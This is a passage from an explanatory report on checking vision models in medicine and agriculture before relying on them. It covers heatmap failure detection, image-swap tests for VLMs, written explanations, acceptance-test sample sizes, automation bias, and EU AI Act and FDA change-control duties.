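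| Hospital | Confidence | Heatmap score | Effect of adding the heatmap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

The heatmaps were useless at the first two hospitals. In Hanoi they contained some information, but adding them made the detector worse. At the NIH, once the detector had taken confidence into account, findings with more heat inside the chest were slightly more likely to be false, so it learned to treat more heat there as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed. Much of this difference probably came from a different mix of findings, because the heat score was close to useless at both hospitals when each type of finding was considered separately. The results for the vision transformer were no more encouraging. With the detector fitted on NIH images, the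 95% intervals excluded a gain above 0.011 for either network at any of the hospitals. Refitting the detector on local labels gave no clear gain for positive findings. It improved the detection of missed findings at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer, but a hospital would need its own labelled cases to get that benefit.

The way DenseNet computes its score helps explain the failure. The network averages its features over the image and then applies a linear layer, so the values in the full heatmap add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The heatmap therefore shows the same evidence as the score, broken down by location, and is not an independent check on it. In a confident false alarm, that evidence is also strong and usually lies in the chest, as it does in a correct detection.

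The heatmap score is crude, because a map can place all its heat inside the chest and still highlight the wrong lung. A radiologist might notice that, but the maps weren't precise enough to rely on it, and the study didn't test how radiologists use them. On 520 findings at Stanford, the hottest point of DenseNet's map fell within the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points marked by other radiologists. Heatmaps may still help developers find a shortcut that recurs across thousands of images, but a map that highlights the right place is little reason to trust the model's answer for a single patient.

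### Answers that don't depend on the image

A VLM can sometimes answer a question correctly without using the image. If most X-rays in a test show the disease named in the question, answering "yes" every time earns a high score. Lotfinia and colleagues tested for this with 2,548 questions. They kept each question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray, in one test with the same correct answer and in another with the opposite answer. A perfect model would keep all its answers in the first test and change them all in the second.

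| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, questions that need the image | Correct answers changed, same-answer swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
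| LLaVA-Med 7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when the correct answer changed. The text-only MedGemma beat both on the full set of questions, and scored 91.8% on a group of 452 questions in which the disease was always present. The other three VLMs used the image, but when the X-ray showed the opposite, they still repeated about half of the answers that had previously been correct.

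An unbalanced test set can also distort comparisons with doctors. On 80 X-rays that all showed the disease in question, LLaVA-Med scored 100% and three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. On a balanced set of 200, two of the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

A vision-only network doesn't receive a question, so it can't guess the answer from the wording. The linear probe in this study had the highest balanced accuracy on questions that need the image (66.0%), although it answered fewer of them. But when the team replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat, the probe still reported the disease 84% of the time. Gemma mostly refused to answer, often with the explanation that there was no chest in the picture. A specialist network therefore needs a separate check that it has received the right kind of image.

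Lotfinia and colleagues tested no frontier models, but they cite earlier work in which the most capable multimodal models answered questions about images that nobody had supplied. The swap test needs only labelled images and ordinary access to a model, so a hospital can run it on a frontier model as easily as on its own model.

### Written explanations

A generative VLM can give reasons for its answer in words, which a specialist network can't. These reasons can help a developer improve the model's accuracy. *ConnectomeBench*, for example, made o4-mini more accurate by finding false assumptions in its reasoning and correcting them in the prompt. But it looked for patterns across answers already known to be wrong, whereas a reviewer has to judge one answer without knowing whether it is right.

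The evidence on using a model's explanations to check its answers is discouraging. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4V on clinical image questions in which more than a third of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning, most often about what was in the image. A reviewer who judged those answers by their explanations might have rejected many that were right. GPT-4V is old, and newer models may give better explanations. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. Those explanations were heatmaps, so the result is only indirect evidence about written ones.

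A written explanation is most useful when it makes a claim the reviewer can check, such as "there is a gap in the membrane at the upper left". The reviewer should check the claim against the image, ideally after forming an opinion without the model's help. A precise location is not proof, since Alshehhi and colleagues' crop model usually drew boxes on a diseased plant even when the question named the wrong disease. Chapagai and colleagues suggest testing written explanations as they tested heatmaps, against the model's own confidence and at several hospitals. Until such tests show a benefit, operators would be unwise to count an explanation as a safeguard.

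### Testing a model on local images

A better safeguard is an acceptance test, in which the operator runs the model on labelled local images before relying on it. The number of images needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus d around an accuracy of p is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of three points, this gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384 images. A margin of five points needs about 138, and a margin of one point about 3,460. The images should be a random sample of those the model will receive. Ten photographs of the same plant don't count as ten independent images.

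Testing a model on rare conditions takes more planning. If one X-ray in fifty shows a disease, 384 random X-rays will include about eight cases, far too few to measure how many the model finds. A hospital can instead choose 384 known cases and 384 healthy X-rays from its archive and measure accuracy on each group separately. It must then calculate what share of flagged patients would have the disease at its normal frequency. If the model gets 90% of each group right, that share is only about 16%, because healthy patients are far more common.

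To compare two models, the operator should test both on the same images and count those that only one model gets right. Suppose there are 40 such images out of 384, and the first model is right on 28 of them and the second on 12. The first model then leads by 4.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 7. Testing the models on two separate sets of 384 images would give a wider interval that includes zero.

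A frontier model needs this test as much as a small one does, because its published scores come from other people's images and prompts and may also reflect contamination. Each new version needs another test, and changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. At $1 per label, the low end of Al-Hamadani's price range for a bounding box drawn by a radiologist, labelling 384 images costs $384, and the operator can reuse the labelled images to test every candidate model.

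If the operator also adjusts a threshold on local images, it needs a separate set of images for the adjustment, because a threshold will look too good on the images used to choose it. After the model goes into use, the operator can continue the test by checking images at random. A business that processes 5,000 images a day and checks one in a hundred will take about eight days to check 384, and a small drop in accuracy could easily go unnoticed during that time.

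### Correcting or stopping a model

When a check reveals a problem, the operator of a small model can change its threshold, retrain it or go back to an earlier version. Retraining takes labels and time, and improving one ability can damage another, so the operator has to repeat the acceptance test after every retraining. The user of a frontier model can rewrite the prompt within minutes or switch to another provider, but can't repair the weights or return to a version that the provider has retired. Both need a way to keep working while the model is off, which for a clinic may mean having enough staff to read the X-rays.

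Reviewers also have to be willing to overrule the model. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough thought. An operator can measure it by adding known wrong answers to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If a model is wrong on 10% of images and reviewers catch 60% of its mistakes, 4% of the final results will be wrong, assuming the reviewers add no mistakes of their own.

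### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns several of these practices into legal duties, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, AI in products falls into this class if it meets two conditions: it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices, and the product needs a third-party assessment. A grower's disease detector or a research laboratory's neuron tracing would normally fall outside these rules. A factory camera that only checks quality would too, because a 2026 amendment excludes quality control unrelated to safety from the meaning of "safety component".

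That amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

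*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers can understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Under *Article 15*, the provider (whoever is responsible for putting the system on the market or into service) must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life. *Article 26* includes requirements for the organisation using the system to assign competent overseers, make sure that any input data it controls is representative, suspend use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep logs for at least six months.

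These duties are the same for small and large models, but they aren't equally hard to meet. The maker of a small diagnostic network can freeze the weights and measure the network's accuracy. A company that builds a diagnostic product on a hosted model has to declare an accuracy that could change if the provider changes the model. Oversight is hard to verify in either case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective.

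### When an operator becomes a provider

A hospital that uses a certified product according to its instructions is not the product's provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, it becomes one if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. Fine-tuning is therefore not the deciding factor, and a hospital could become a provider just by prompting a general-purpose system to make diagnoses, if that use counts as high-risk.

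Retraining a certified product may count as a substantial modification, but not if the original provider planned the change and had it assessed in advance. The boundary is still unclear. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels research centre.

When someone else becomes the provider of a system, the July 2026 amendments require the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This could greatly help a hospital using a frontier model. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk, so the hospital should read the terms of use first.

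According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an operator that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the operator can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields.

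Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either limit. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter VLM with three passes over 10,000 images of 1,500 tokens each would therefore take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/14,000 of the lower limit. This doesn't make a laboratory the provider of a general-purpose model, but using the result for diagnosis could still make it the provider of a high-risk system.

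### Planned changes to American medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs new clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can seek permission in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

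This suits a small network well. A manufacturer could plan to retrain its pneumonia detector on images from new scanners and commit to releasing the update only if it finds at least 90% of cases on a fixed test set and does no worse on the old scanners. The plan covers only the manufacturer's updates, so a hospital couldn't use it to retrain the device on its own.

A device built on a hosted frontier model is much harder to fit into a predetermined change control plan. Its manufacturer can write a protocol for testing a replacement model, but can't describe in advance how the provider will change that model. The manufacturer would need a contract that keeps the authorised version available until the replacement has passed the tests and, if the plan doesn't cover the change, until the FDA has reviewed the change.
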